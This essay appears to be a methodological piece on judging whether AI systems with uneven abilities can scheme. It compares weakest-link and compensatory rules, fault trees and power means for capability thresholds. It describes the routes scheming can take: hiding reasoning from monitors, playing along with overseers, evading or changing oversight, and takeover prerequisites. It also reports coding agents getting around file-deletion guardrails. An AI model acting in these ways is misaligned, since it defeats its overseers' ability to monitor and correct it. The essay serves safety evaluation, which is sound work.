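# Can an AI's Strengths Make Up for Its Weaknesses in Scheming? Weakest-Link and Compensatory Readings of Capability Thresholds

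## What scheming requires and why uneven abilities make it hard to judge

In AI safety, scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend (following Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*). This excludes a chatbot that openly gives bad advice, because it hides nothing, and a model that tells a single lie when a user presses it, because it has no strategy. Scheming takes skill, so developers and outside evaluators test models for the skills it seems to need. If a model lacks one of them, they may conclude that it is safe with respect to scheming. That conclusion is harder to draw for today's models, which are extremely good at some of these skills and rather poor at others.

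Suppose a developer builds a model that recalls nearly everything it has read, works hundreds of times faster than a person, and knows more law, chemistry and network administration than any one human could learn. But it plans worse than a competent professional, leaving out steps and mistaking which steps depend on others. On long tasks it loses coherence, and after a few hours it redoes finished work or drifts from its original purpose. Can this model scheme?

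The model is invented, but its ability profile is similar to those researchers have measured. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimated ability profiles for six Google and OpenAI systems from about 19,500 test items. Memory for facts was strongest in five of the six, while planning and reasoning about actions and objects were generally weakest. Weak abilities can improve quickly, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning and the next-best system scored 2.37, which is a more than sixfold difference because the scale is logarithmic. None of the six is still at the frontier, and the test items include little long-horizon planning. The study is therefore better evidence for the general shape of these profiles than for how weak planning is in the newest models.

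### What the terms mean

A prerequisite for scheming is something a model cannot scheme without. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists three prerequisites for the kind of scheming in which a model fakes good behaviour during training. The model must have situational awareness, which means understanding that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the current training episode ends. And it must believe that scoring well now will get it, or other AIs, more power later. Only part of this list is about ability, since caring about the future is a matter of goals. Carlsmith also notes that situational awareness comes in degrees, and that a model plausibly doesn't need to know which server it runs on to start scheming. So an assessor who has identified a prerequisite must also work out how much of it the model needs.

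A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a developer treats a risk as possible and must provide further safeguards or arguments. For instance, a company might decide to treat a model as possibly able to sabotage a week-long software project once the model can finish half of a set of such projects unaided.

Below the threshold, the developer can make an inability argument: the system is safe because it lacks an ability that the harm requires. For example, a text-only model with no access to other software cannot eavesdrop on a phone call. Inability arguments are attractive because they don't require knowing the system's intentions, which are hard to determine.

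A jagged profile is a set of abilities whose peaks and troughs differ markedly from those of humans. A person who can recite the tax code can usually also keep the basic facts in mind while filling in a tax return, but a model may recite the code and fail to complete the return. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers can assume adult applicants share a foundation of basic abilities and look only at what sets one applicant apart from another. Neither employers nor safety assessors can assume this of AI systems. An assessor therefore can't take excellent recall as evidence of decent planning, or poor planning as evidence that the rest of the system is harmless.

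### Ability, inclination and opportunity

To scheme, a system needs the propensity, the capability and the opportunity. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes propensity, the tendency to attempt an act, from capability, the ability to perform it, and uses shutdown as an example. One system may try to stop researchers from switching it off without knowing which commands would work, while another may succeed when told to but never try unprompted. Even a system that is both able and inclined to scheme has little opportunity if its owner only lets it sort email into spam and not spam.

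Researchers can test ability and inclination separately. *SchemeArena* (2026) describes a design that places AI agents in simulated workplaces with tools, data and files. To test inclination, the experimenters look for the conditions under which agents scheme on their own. To test ability, they give the agents guidance and look for the factors that let them carry out the scheme.

The question about the uneven model is only whether it can scheme. Ability comes first because a model that can't scheme won't, whatever its goals. But a model with this ability may never use it, so *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) treats scheming capability as a first, incomplete warning sign.

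The assessor also has to specify which act of scheming they mean, because different acts demand very different abilities. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports that coding agents got around guardrails meant to stop them from deleting files, and important files were lost. That takes little planning, so the uneven model could very likely do it already. A covert campaign against its own developer that runs for months demands much more, and the model's weak planning and loss of coherence might cause it to fail.

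### The weakest-link answer

On one view, the uneven model's weaknesses would prevent it from scheming on that scale. Such scheming has a conjunctive structure, meaning that every requirement must be met and strength in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Prunty and colleagues call such tasks "bottlenecked" and give the example of driving: a person with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without the procedural memory for the learned movements.

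Secrecy makes this view more plausible for scheming than for ordinary work. Someone who plans a conference badly can usually fix the mistakes in the open, but a schemer who makes a mistake may get caught, which ends the scheme. If a plan has twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and the model can't repair a failed step, the whole plan succeeds about 12% of the time. Knowing more chemistry doesn't change that number. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) leans the same way. It suggests, as a hypothesis that needs testing, that a very uneven system might pose less risk of escaping human control than an even one, because it would still depend on people for what it does badly.

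If the weakest-link answer is right, a low planning score is reassuring by itself, however high the model scores on recall. The assessor needs only one solid result showing that the model is weak at a required skill.

### The compensatory answer

The compensatory view distinguishes skills from functions. A skill is an ability of the model, such as recall or planning. A function is something that must get done for the scenario to succeed, whichever skill, tool or helper does it. Tests mostly measure skills rather than functions. On this view, strength in one skill can wholly or partly offset weakness in another, so a model might perform a function in a way a human never would.

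There is some evidence that strengths can make up for weaknesses in ordinary work. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and procedural memory, but Prunty and colleagues observe that AI systems often succeed at coding by matching statistical patterns. Tools can also fill gaps. For example, a monitoring program that tracks background activity can make up for a model's lack of a sense that objects persist. By the same reasoning, a model with uneven abilities might recall a plan from memory if it can't invent one, or keep notes if it can't otherwise keep track of what it is doing.

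The compensatory answer is weaker than it sounds if it rests only on these possibilities. To show how one ability can cover for another, Prunty and colleagues give the example of a person who makes up for a poor memory for future tasks through structured planning. The uneven model needs its memory to make up for weak planning instead, and nothing guarantees that it will.

A model also needs some self-knowledge to compensate for a weakness, because its strengths only help if it applies them to that weakness. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) says that competent adults can work around their weak areas, and gives the example of a procrastinating student who works harder after getting a D on a midterm. Current models often fail to notice that they need to do this. In a chess endgame, for example, the coding agent Claude Code stuck with a bad strategy instead of looking for another. The paper concedes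 that a later release may well fix this particular failure, and a human or a second program can notice the problem for the model.

If the compensatory answer is right, an assessor can conclude little from a low planning score alone. The assessor would also have to know what else the model could use to plan, and whether that substitute works.

### One table of results, two verdicts

The choice between the two readings matters because they often lead to different conclusions, as an invented example illustrates. Abilities are scored out of 100, and 60 is both the level of a competent professional and the threshold. The example compares the uneven model with an even one that is slightly better than a professional at everything.

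| | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98 | 62 |
| Speed | 99 | 62 |
| Breadth of knowledge | 97 | 62 |
| Planning | 40 | 62 |
| Coherence over long tasks | 35 | 62 |
| Plain average | 74 | 62 |
| Lowest score | 35 | 62 |

An assessor who uses the average score finds both models over the threshold and worries more about the uneven one. An assessor who uses the lowest score clears the uneven model and worries only about the even one. They disagree because they combine the scores differently, not because either measured them wrongly. Averaging is the simplest rule that lets strengths offset weaknesses, and it is enough to reverse which model seems more worrying. A plain average of five skills should not, however, be taken as a serious measure of scheming ability.

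The same thing happens with real scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) graded GPT-5 on ten broad abilities modelled on human intelligence tests. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, and zero for storing new long-term memories. With the ten abilities weighted equally, its total was 57%, where 100% matches a well-educated adult. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reported a plain average of 58% for the same ten scores, then applied rules that penalize low scores more heavily. Under the strictest rule it tabulated, GPT-5 scored 0%.

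Fourati presents the stricter rules as the more sober way to judge progress, and for that purpose he has a point, since they stop a few spectacular results from hiding a weakness. But in a safety assessment, a rule that lowers a model's score for its worst skill also makes the model look less dangerous. Anyone who borrows a strict rule from the debate about general intelligence because it seems prudent will be reassured more often.

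Another problem with borrowing scores of this kind is that the tests screen out compensatory strategies, which somebody assessing the uneven model needs to see. Hendrycks and colleagues tested narrow abilities one at a time, in part because a model might solve broader tasks through such strategies. That design is sensible for finding out which abilities a model has.

### Strict in places

Some requirements of scheming may be strict while others allow substitutes, so we don't have to choose between the weakest-link and compensatory readings. On the face of it, this mix is the most likely arrangement. A model that has no idea anyone oversees it has no reason to hide anything, and being faster won't give it that idea. But a model that needs to remember which false story it told to whom could use either good recall or a private file of notes.

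A skill can also have a floor, a level below which no amount of another skill suffices. Above the floor, other skills can compensate. Morris and colleagues suspect something similar about AI's effects on society at large, for which some minimal memory or planning is probably necessary however good the AI is at mathematics. The uneven model scored 40 on planning. If a months-long covert campaign requires at least 50, the model fails regardless of its recall. If the floor is 30, whether the model can succeed depends on how much its recall and speed can add. A more precise planning test wouldn't tell the assessor where the floor is.

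### The order of the work

The assessor therefore has to begin by listing the functions that the feared scenario needs, before looking at scores and without assuming which skill performs each function. The next step is to choose a combining rule, the formula or logic that turns several skill levels into one overall judgement. The rule is a claim about how abilities work together, so the assessor should test it on data from tasks where the outcome is known. The assessor should then examine each proposed substitution separately, because recall may substitute for planning even if speed does not substitute for coherence, or the reverse. Thresholds should be set last, because a company that starts by drawing a line on the planning scale has already assumed the weakest-link answer, perhaps without noticing.

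It also matters that the assessor settles the rule before looking at the results. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with the attempts of the 1970s to teach apes to use language. Those researchers didn't define success in advance, and they often judged that they had seen it. Then one of them, Herb Terrace, systematically reviewed recordings of sessions with his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unwittingly prompting the signs. The temptation to see what one expects is at least as great when a model's abilities are uneven, because its results will nearly always include a high score that could justify alarm and a low one that could justify release.

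## Listing what must get done for scheming to succeed

An AI system that causes a disaster by scheming must be able to scheme, must actually do it, and must cause the harm as a result. Balesni and colleagues write this as a product of three probabilities:

P(disaster through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(disaster, if it will scheme)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can scheme, a 10% chance that it will if it can, and a 20% chance that disaster follows if it does. The product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. The three events don't need to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier events. Balesni and colleagues think current methods would very likely get such figures wrong. They use the product to separate arguments by which probability they affect. An argument that the model can't scheme lowers the first probability,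 and evidence about its goals lowers the second.

The product is zero if any of its three probabilities is zero, so all three conditions must hold. This doesn't establish the weakest-link reading, because "can scheme", though a single factor, covers many skills, and some of these may be able to replace each other.

A zero would rule out only scheming. A malicious person could still fine-tune a model to plant security holes in software, even if the model could never have come up with the plan itself. An inability argument must therefore also assume that a model incapable of scheming won't cause the same harm in some other way, an assumption Balesni and colleagues state separately.

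### From a map of abilities to one number

Evaluators estimate ability by testing, and most tests for dangerous capabilities follow four steps, according to Balesni and colleagues:

1. Draw a capability graph, in which each node is an ability and each arrow shows that one ability depends on or influences another.
2. Choose tasks that measure the abilities in the graph.
3. Run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can solve the task.
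4. Combine these probabilities into an overall probability that the model has the ability at the top of the graph.

In practice, evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities.

When a model is strong in some capabilities and weak in others, the verdict depends largely on how the evaluators combine the results, which the graph alone doesn't specify. An arrow from planning to scheming shows that planning matters, but not whether scheming without it is impossible or merely harder, or whether good recall could replace it. The graph therefore needs a label wherever arrows meet, stating whether the model needs all of the inputs or only one.

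The method also assumes that the graph contains every ability that could let the system cause harm in the given setting. Balesni and colleagues point out that there is no agreed procedure for making sure of this. If evaluators forget a requirement, they will overestimate the model, but if they forget an alternative way of meeting a requirement, they will underestimate it. The second mistake is the dangerous one in a safety assessment, and it is easy to make because people who draw up such lists naturally think of how people do things.

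The tests must also cover every ability in the graph, or evaluators must have good reason to believe that a model which does badly on the existing tests would also do badly on the missing ones. A jagged profile undermines that inference, since a model may fail six related tests and pass the seventh. Evaluators will still be tempted to rely on it because good tests are expensive.

Balesni and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary company that wants to use an AI agent to build training datasets for other models. The agent can complete tasks that take a research engineer six to eight hours. The company tests the underlying model for three forms of what the paper calls scheming reasoning:

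- Visible reasoning appears in the model's outputs, where a person or another AI system could easily spot it.
- Obfuscated reasoning also appears in the outputs, but in a disguised form.
- Hidden reasoning leaves no visible intermediate outputs in the deployment, for instance because it takes place inside the network or on a scratchpad that nobody monitors.

In the example, the model does well on most tests of visible reasoning and has a basic ability to obfuscate. The company can't make the inability argument, because people won't always be watching the agent's reasoning and it could scheme unnoticed.

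The results are invented, so they aren't evidence about any real model, but they show how a badly written list of requirements can mislead. If an assessor had listed "must be good at disguising its reasoning", this model might have passed as safe. The actual requirement is that nobody notices the reasoning, which is met here because the company doesn't look at it.

### Strict above, permissive below

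Balesni and colleagues define scheming reasoning as the basic ability to come up with scheming as a strategy and carry it out in at least some settings. The definition takes for granted that the model has a goal and a strong incentive to scheme for it, so it concerns ability only. The model must be able to recognise that a party with opposing goals has influence, through some kind of oversight, over whether it achieves its own. It must also be able to realise that it should respond in at least one of three ways, and then do so. It can play along with the overseers' goals and bide its time, it can try to disempower or evade the oversight, or it can try to change the overseers' goals. In logical form:

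recognition AND (playing along OR evading OR changing their goals)

The definition requires a model to meet every condition at the upper level but only one at the lower level. A model that can't recognise any opposed overseer fails, however good it would be at the rest. A model that recognises the overseer but is hopeless at persuasion can still qualify by playing along. Each of the three responses also requires the model both to realise that it should respond in this way and to manage to do it. For example, a model that decides to bide its time and then announces its decision has realised that it should play along but failed to do so.

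The three responses require quite different skills. Playing along mostly means doing what the developers wanted anyway, which a model trained to be helpful has practiced a lot. Changing the overseers' goals takes persuasion, and wide knowledge helps with that. Weak planning therefore probably wouldn't harm all three equally.

Balesni and colleagues propose a test that shows why the structure matters when a model fails. The agent has a goal and finds evidence that its developers want something else. It is then put in one situation that is plainly training and another that is plainly deployment, and passes only if it follows the developers' goal in training and its own in deployment. An agent that fails may not have recognised the conflict, or it may have recognised it but done a poor job of pretending to share the developers' goal. Only failing to recognise the conflict would rule out all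 three responses.

The phrase "in at least some settings" also sets a low bar, because an AI can meet it by playing along for one conversation. An assessor worried about a covert campaign lasting months has to add to the list whatever else that campaign needs, including some way of keeping it on course and the ability to do the damage at the end.

### Skills, dispositions and functions

Other lists of prerequisites mix knowledge with propensities. Carlsmith gives three prerequisites for scheming in training. Situational awareness concerns what the model knows, caring about what happens after the training episode is a propensity, and believing that a good score now will bring power later is a bit of both.

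Scheming does not even require full situational awareness. Carlsmith distinguishes general information about the world, including how machine learning works, from information about the model's own place in it, such as which company is training it. A model could lack much of the second kind and still reason that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will probably do best by performing well now and gaining power later.

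He has also set out what an AI would need to attempt a takeover of the world rationally, and most of it applies to lesser kinds of power-seeking too. Four of the conditions concern its capacity to act as an agent. It must be able to search over plans, choose between them and execute them. Planning must actually drive its behaviour, since a language model may be able to produce good plans without its output coming from any such process. Its later behaviour must be coherent enough to carry out the plan. And the plans it considers must include one for taking over. The uneven model is most likely to fail on coherence, much like a person who resolves to go to the gym every day but doesn't go.

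The table sorts these items into skills, dispositions and functions. Neither Balesni and colleagues nor Carlsmith sorts them this way, and a few rows are debatable.

| Requirement | Needed for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an overseer with opposing goals | Scheming reasoning | Function |
| Playing along, evading oversight or changing the overseers' goals | Scheming reasoning | Three alternative functions, of which one is enough |
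| Understanding training and what it rewards | Scheming in training | Skill that helps with recognition |
| Caring about what happens after the episode | Scheming in training | Disposition |
| Believing that a good score now brings power later | Scheming in training | Skill to reach the belief, disposition to act on it |
| Searching over plans and choosing between them | Takeover attempt | Skill |
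| Acting on plans | Takeover attempt | Disposition |
| Getting the chosen plan carried out | Takeover attempt | Function |
| Considering a takeover plan at all | Takeover attempt | Part skill, part disposition |

The dispositions bear on whether the system will scheme, so someone assessing its ability to scheme can set them aside. The rest of the assessment depends on the difference between skills and functions.

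Coherent execution means that the plan chosen now gets carried out later. Good memory could meet this condition, and so could a file of notes or a second program that reminds the model of its goal every hour. A long scheme needs this function, but it may not need the model itself to be good at staying coherent if something else keeps it on track. In general, a function can be indispensable even though no single skill is, because several skills may be able to perform it.

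Balesni and colleagues make the same point about testing with an example from physics. The function is getting the right answer, and for some problems a model can do that either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation. Suppose evaluators want to see the model at its best, so they fine-tune it on examples that all use derivation. The model will then be less likely to try a simulation, and if simulation was its strength, they will underestimate how well it can solve physics problems.

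Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that a misaligned AI needs both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most capable humans to cause severe harm, and that the model lacked at least one of them. This is a weakest-link argument because it needs to show only one shortfall. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month review of the argument by six outside reviewers, who objected that DeepMind had tested the language model by itself, whereas a deployed system also has prompts, memory and tools. These can supply facts about the deployment that the model would otherwise have to work out, so the model may know its situation despite a low score on awareness.

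This is a good objection to the inference, but it isn't evidence that the gap gets filled. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, had to draw their own diagram of the deployed system, and didn't test whether supplying the facts makes up for weak awareness. Still, anyone who relies on a low awareness score now has to explain why the surrounding system wouldn't compensate for it.

The reviewers also offered two historical counterexamples to the claim about stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither disaster took any stealth, which refutes the claim that severe harm always requires it. The examples also suggest that a schemer with the right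 access might need less stealth than DeepMind assumed. But both were accidents, and scheming is covert by definition, so they don't show that a schemer could do without concealment altogether.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting a similar claim to harm "via scheming". It then splits situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, being able to relate facts to objectives, and actively seeking information about the current deployment and oversight. The third part is a disposition, and it does not seem strictly necessary, because a model doesn't need to seek information that is already in its prompt. The paper says future versions of its safety case will probably drop the inability argument.

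### Fault trees and cut sets

Engineers have long used fault tree analysis to represent requirements and alternatives. As NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains, the analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as the failure of a main engine, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that would cause it. The junctions in the tree are called gates. An AND gate produces its output only if all of its inputs occur, and an OR gate does so if any of them occurs.

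The useful tree for an inability argument is the one that shows how the scheme can fail. Under the definition of scheming reasoning, the scheme fails if the model doesn't recognise the overseer, OR if it fails at playing along AND at evading AND at changing the overseers' goals. The ANDs and ORs are swapped relative to the tree for success, because any one failure prevents success when several things are required, but every route has to fail when there are several ways to succeed.

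A cut set is a set of functions whose joint failure blocks every route to the outcome. It is minimal if every member is needed to block the routes. This tree has two minimal cut sets:

- recognition, by itself
- playing along, evading and changing the overseers' goals, all together

IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a minimal cut set with only one member a single point of failure. Engineers look for these so they can add backups, whereas a safety assessor hopes to find one because a single well-established inability is then enough to rule out the scheme.

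An inability argument based on a list of functions therefore has to show that the model fails at every member of at least one cut set. The weakest-link reading is correct for recognition but wrong for evasion, since a model that is useless at evading oversight may still be able to play along. To argue from a low score on a skill, the assessor must also show that no other skill, tool or helper can perform the function.

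NASA warns that a fault tree contains only the faults its analyst considers realistic, and that every event in it either happens or doesn't. That is a crude way to treat capabilities that come in degrees, such as situational awareness. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) raises two further problems. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and transmission lines, but can't easily divide a neural network into working parts. And unlike most hardware, an AI system may find paths to failure that nobody put in the tree.

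Listing functions partly avoids the problem of parts, since it divides the task and leaves the network whole. It doesn't help with unforeseen paths. If the model finds a fourth way of dealing with its overseers, the cut set of three responses no longer blocks every path, and an argument that relied on it fails. An argument that relied on recognition still holds if the new path also requires the model to recognise the overseer.

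### A worked example

Putting numbers on the tree shows how much each function matters. Suppose an assessor gives a 0.9 chance that a model can recognise an opposed overseer, 0.5 that it can play along, 0.2 that it can evade oversight and 0.1 that it can change the overseers' goals. These figures are illustrative, and for now they are independent, so learning whether the model can do one of these things wouldn't change the odds for the others.

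The chance that the model can do none of the three responses is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the chance that it can do at least one is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. It must also be capable of recognition, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576. The table shows how this result changes when the assessor removes or adds a function.

| Change | At least one response | Whole scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.576 |
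| Can't change the overseers' goals | 0.60 | 0.540 |
| Can't evade oversight | 0.55 | 0.495 |
| Can't play along | 0.28 | 0.252 |
| Can't do any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Can't recognise the overseer | 0.64 | 0 |
| Has a fourth response, with a chance of 0.3 | 0.748 | 0.673 |

Recognition is the model's strongest function, and the others all depend on it. Its weakest is changing the overseers' goals, and losing that function entirely barely lowers the total. An assessor who took the lowest of the four figures as the overall result would report 0.1, which is too low by a factor of nearly six. Even losing the best response reduces the total by only a little more than half. The last row shows how an incomplete list can understate the total, since adding a moderately promising response that nobody had thought of raises it by about a sixth.

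The calculation treats the figures as the assessor's confidence that the model has each ability, so it is right to count all three responses. If the figures were instead chances of success on a single attempt, 0.64 would be too high, because a schemer that tries one response and fails may be caught before it can try another. Its best choice would then be to play along straight away, for a total of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

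### When abilities rise and fall together

Abilities are rarely independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. Several functions may draw on the same skill, or the assessor may be unsure about something that affects all the estimates. Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. NASA, for example, models a design with three redundant seals twice, first with only independent failures and then with a common cause included, because three seals offer much less protection if the same thing can ruin all of them.

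Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the tests did or didn't bring out the model's full ability. If they didn't, the model's chances are 1.0 for recognition and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three responses. If they did, its chances are 0.8 for recognition and 0.2, 0 and 0 for the responses. The averages are still 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, as before. But the chance that at least one response works is now 0.904 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, which averages 0.552 instead of 0.64. The average is lower because the responses tend to fail together, so when one fails, another is less likely to work.

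Multiplying 0.552 by 0.9 gives 0.497, which is too low because recognition is also more likely in the strong case, when the responses are available. The correct total is 0.532, the average of 1.0 × 0.904 and 0.8 × 0.2. Positive correlation therefore lowers the chance that at least one alternative works and raises the chance that all requirements hold. These effects partly cancel out in this example, but there is no general reason to expect that.

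If the assessor knows nothing about the correlations, the same four figures are compatible with any total from 0.4 to 0.8. The total is 0.8 if no two responses ever work in the same case and recognition is present whenever one of them works. It is 0.4 if the two weaker responses work only when playing along does and every failure of recognition falls in a case where playing along would work. Reporting 0.576 would suggest far more knowledge than the assessor has. Intuitions about people don't narrow the range much when the AI's profile is jagged.

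The most important kind of dependence is a skill that every alternative needs. Suppose that playing along, evading oversight and changing the overseers' goals all require the model to stay coherent for weeks, and that it has a 0.3 chance of doing so. Coherence then belongs outside the brackets, as a requirement alongside recognition, and the total falls to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.173. Multiplying each response's probability by 0.3 separately would give about 0.20, because that treats a single chance of staying coherent as three independent ones. If the model can't stay coherent at all, the three responses can't back each other up, because they all fail together and the total is zero. The weakest-link reading then applies to coherence as it does to recognition, unless notes, a second program or a human helper can keep the scheme on course instead.

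## Choosing a rule for combining skill levels

The fault tree used the probability that a model has each ability at all. Test results are usually levels instead, such as 95 out of 100 for recall and 30 for planning. One mathematical family covers the usual rules for combining these levels, from full compensation to a strict weakest link.

### The power mean

Suppose a system has n skills with positive scores s₁ to sₙ. Their power mean with exponent p is:

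M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the pth root of that average. With p = 1, it is the ordinary average (arithmetic mean). With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it requires dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, so mathematicians use that value for p = 0. As p decreases without limit, the power mean approaches the lowest score.

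Fourati calls p a compensability exponent because a weak skill lowers the result more when p is smaller. If all the scores are equal, every exponent gives the same result, so the choice of rule matters only for systems with uneven skill levels.

Suppose a system scores 95 for recall, 95 for speed, 90 for breadth of knowledge, 30 for planning and 20 for coherence over long tasks, and the threshold is 50.

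| Rule | Exponent | Calculation | Result | Reaches 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 330 / 5 | 66 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0 | fifth root of 487,350,000 | 55 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 5 / (1/95 + 1/95 + 1/90 + 1/30 + 1/20) | 43 | No |
| Minimum | falls without limit | lowest of the five | 20 | No |

The verdict changes at an exponent p of about −0.4. Few people have intuitions about exponents, so it's easier to ask how many points of recall would make up for losing one point of coherence. For small changes to this system, the answer is (95/20)^(1−p), which is 1 point under the arithmetic mean, about 5 under the geometric mean and about 23 under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, no amount of recall makes up for the loss. These amounts depend on how low the weaker skill already is. If coherence were 60 instead of 20, the harmonic mean would require only about 2.5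 points of recall instead of 23.

The family also includes values of p above 1. With p = 2, the system's combined score is 74, and as p increases without limit, the combined score approaches 95, the system's highest individual score. Prunty and colleagues call this range "ultra compensatory" because one standout strength can dominate the result.

The minimum and maximum correspond to the AND and OR gates of a fault tree. The minimum is high only if every score is high, while the maximum is high if any score is. A tree can use both rules, taking the minimum where every function is necessary and the maximum where one skill can substitute for another. Suppose a covert campaign needs a plan and something to keep it on course. The system could get the plan by planning or by recalling one, and suppose, very generously, that recall does this at its full score of 95. Only coherence, which scores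 20, keeps the campaign on course. Both functions are necessary, so the overall result is 20. If someone gives the system a file of notes that keeps the campaign on course at a level of 70, the result rises to 70. A single exponent for all five skills can't represent this, because it treats every pair of skills as equally good substitutes.

An unweighted power mean is also unaffected by which skill has which score. If the same system instead scored 95 on planning and 30 on recall, all four results in the table would stay the same, though the system would probably be much more worrying. Reynolds (2026) argues more generally in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a report must preserve the detail that later claims will depend on, because relevantly different cases can look identical once aggregated. Weighting the skills reduces the problem, but someone then has to justify the weights.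 At a minimum, an assessor who publishes a combined score should also publish the separate scores, so that a reader who doubts the rule can try another.

### The soft minimum

Prunty and colleagues used a related rule to work out their ability profiles. For each test question they calculated a margin for every skill the question demands, meaning the system's level minus the level demanded. They then combined the K margins, m₁ to m_K:

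soft minimum = −(1/τ) × log((e^(−τm₁) + e^(−τm₂) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K)

Here log is the natural logarithm and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The term e^(−τm) is large when a margin m is low, so the lowest margins contribute most to the sum, and a higher temperature strengthens this effect. The formula approaches the plain average of the margins as τ approaches 0, and the lowest margin as τ grows without limit. Temperature works in the opposite direction here from how it works in language models, since a high temperature makes this rule stricter.

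Applying the formula directly to the five scores, instead of to margins, gives these results:

| Temperature | Soft minimum |
|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 1 | 22 |
| Growing without limit | 20 |

The soft minimum depends on differences between scores, while the power mean depends on ratios. The soft minimum therefore treats scores of 10 and 20 as just as uneven as scores of 80 and 90, while the power mean treats the first pair as far more uneven. The soft minimum also works with zeros and negative numbers, which the geometric and harmonic means can't always handle.

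The soft minimum and the power mean are the same rule on different scales. Prunty and colleagues measure skill on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the underlying ability by the same factor. The soft minimum of a set of logarithms is the logarithm of a power mean with p = −τ, where τ is the temperature. Averaging the paper's margins therefore corresponds to taking the geometric mean of the underlying ratios, and setting τ = 1 gives the harmonic mean. Two assessors who both took an average can still disagree about how far recall makes up for poor planning if one averaged the logarithms and the other averaged the underlying ratios.

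Prunty and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 because it worked best overall on simulated systems, and they left it to future work to check whether real tasks behave the same way. When matching systems to jobs, they used a weighted power mean with p = 0 and treated the exponent as the user's choice. That is reasonable for an employer, who may prefer an all-rounder to a specialist. But whether recall can offset poor planning in a covert campaign depends on how such campaigns work, not on what the assessor prefers.

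### Where a floor comes from

Some combining rules imply a floor and others don't, which is easiest to see with two skills. Give recall and planning equal weight, set the threshold at 50 and let recall be 100. The planning score x that the system needs is then:

- Arithmetic mean: (100 + x) / 2 = 50, so x = 0.
- Geometric mean: √(100x) = 50, so x = 25.
- Harmonic mean: 2 / (1/100 + 1/x) = 50, so 1/x = 0.03 and x is about 33.
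- Minimum: x = 50.

These answers differ, but only by degree. The picture changes if recall keeps growing past 100, on a scale with no upper limit.

| Recall | Planning needed, arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.5 | 25.6 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 25.1 | 50 |
| Without limit | 0 | approaches 0 | approaches 25 | 50 |

Under the geometric mean, the system needs a planning score of at least 2,500 divided by its recall. This requirement approaches zero as recall grows, so enough recall can make up for any planning score above zero. The harmonic mean depends on recall only through its reciprocal, which can't fall below zero, so the mean can't exceed twice the planning score. A system with a planning score below 25 therefore can't reach the threshold of 50, whatever its recall.

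The same reasoning works for any negative exponent. If w is the weak skill's share of the total weight and T is the threshold, the floor is T × w^(1/|p|). With two equally weighted skills and a threshold of 50, an exponent of −0.5 puts the floor at 12.5, and an exponent of −2 puts it at about 35. With an exponent of zero or more, there is no floor.

The soft minimum can have a floor too. With two skills, unlimited recall can raise the result at most log(2)/τ points above the planning score. When the temperature τ is 0.05, that limit is about 14 points, so reaching a threshold of 50 requires a planning score of at least about 36. When τ is 0.01, the limit is about 69 points, which is more than the threshold itself, so planning has no floor above zero.

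Under the power mean, padding the list of skills with a system's strengths makes it easier for the system to reach the threshold. Suppose an assessor starts with recall and planning, then adds speed, breadth and mathematical knowledge and weights all five equally. Planning's share of the weight falls from a half to a fifth, and its floor under the harmonic mean falls from 25 to 10, even though the task is the same and the assessor has learned nothing new about planning. The list and the weights should therefore come from an analysis of what the scheme requires.

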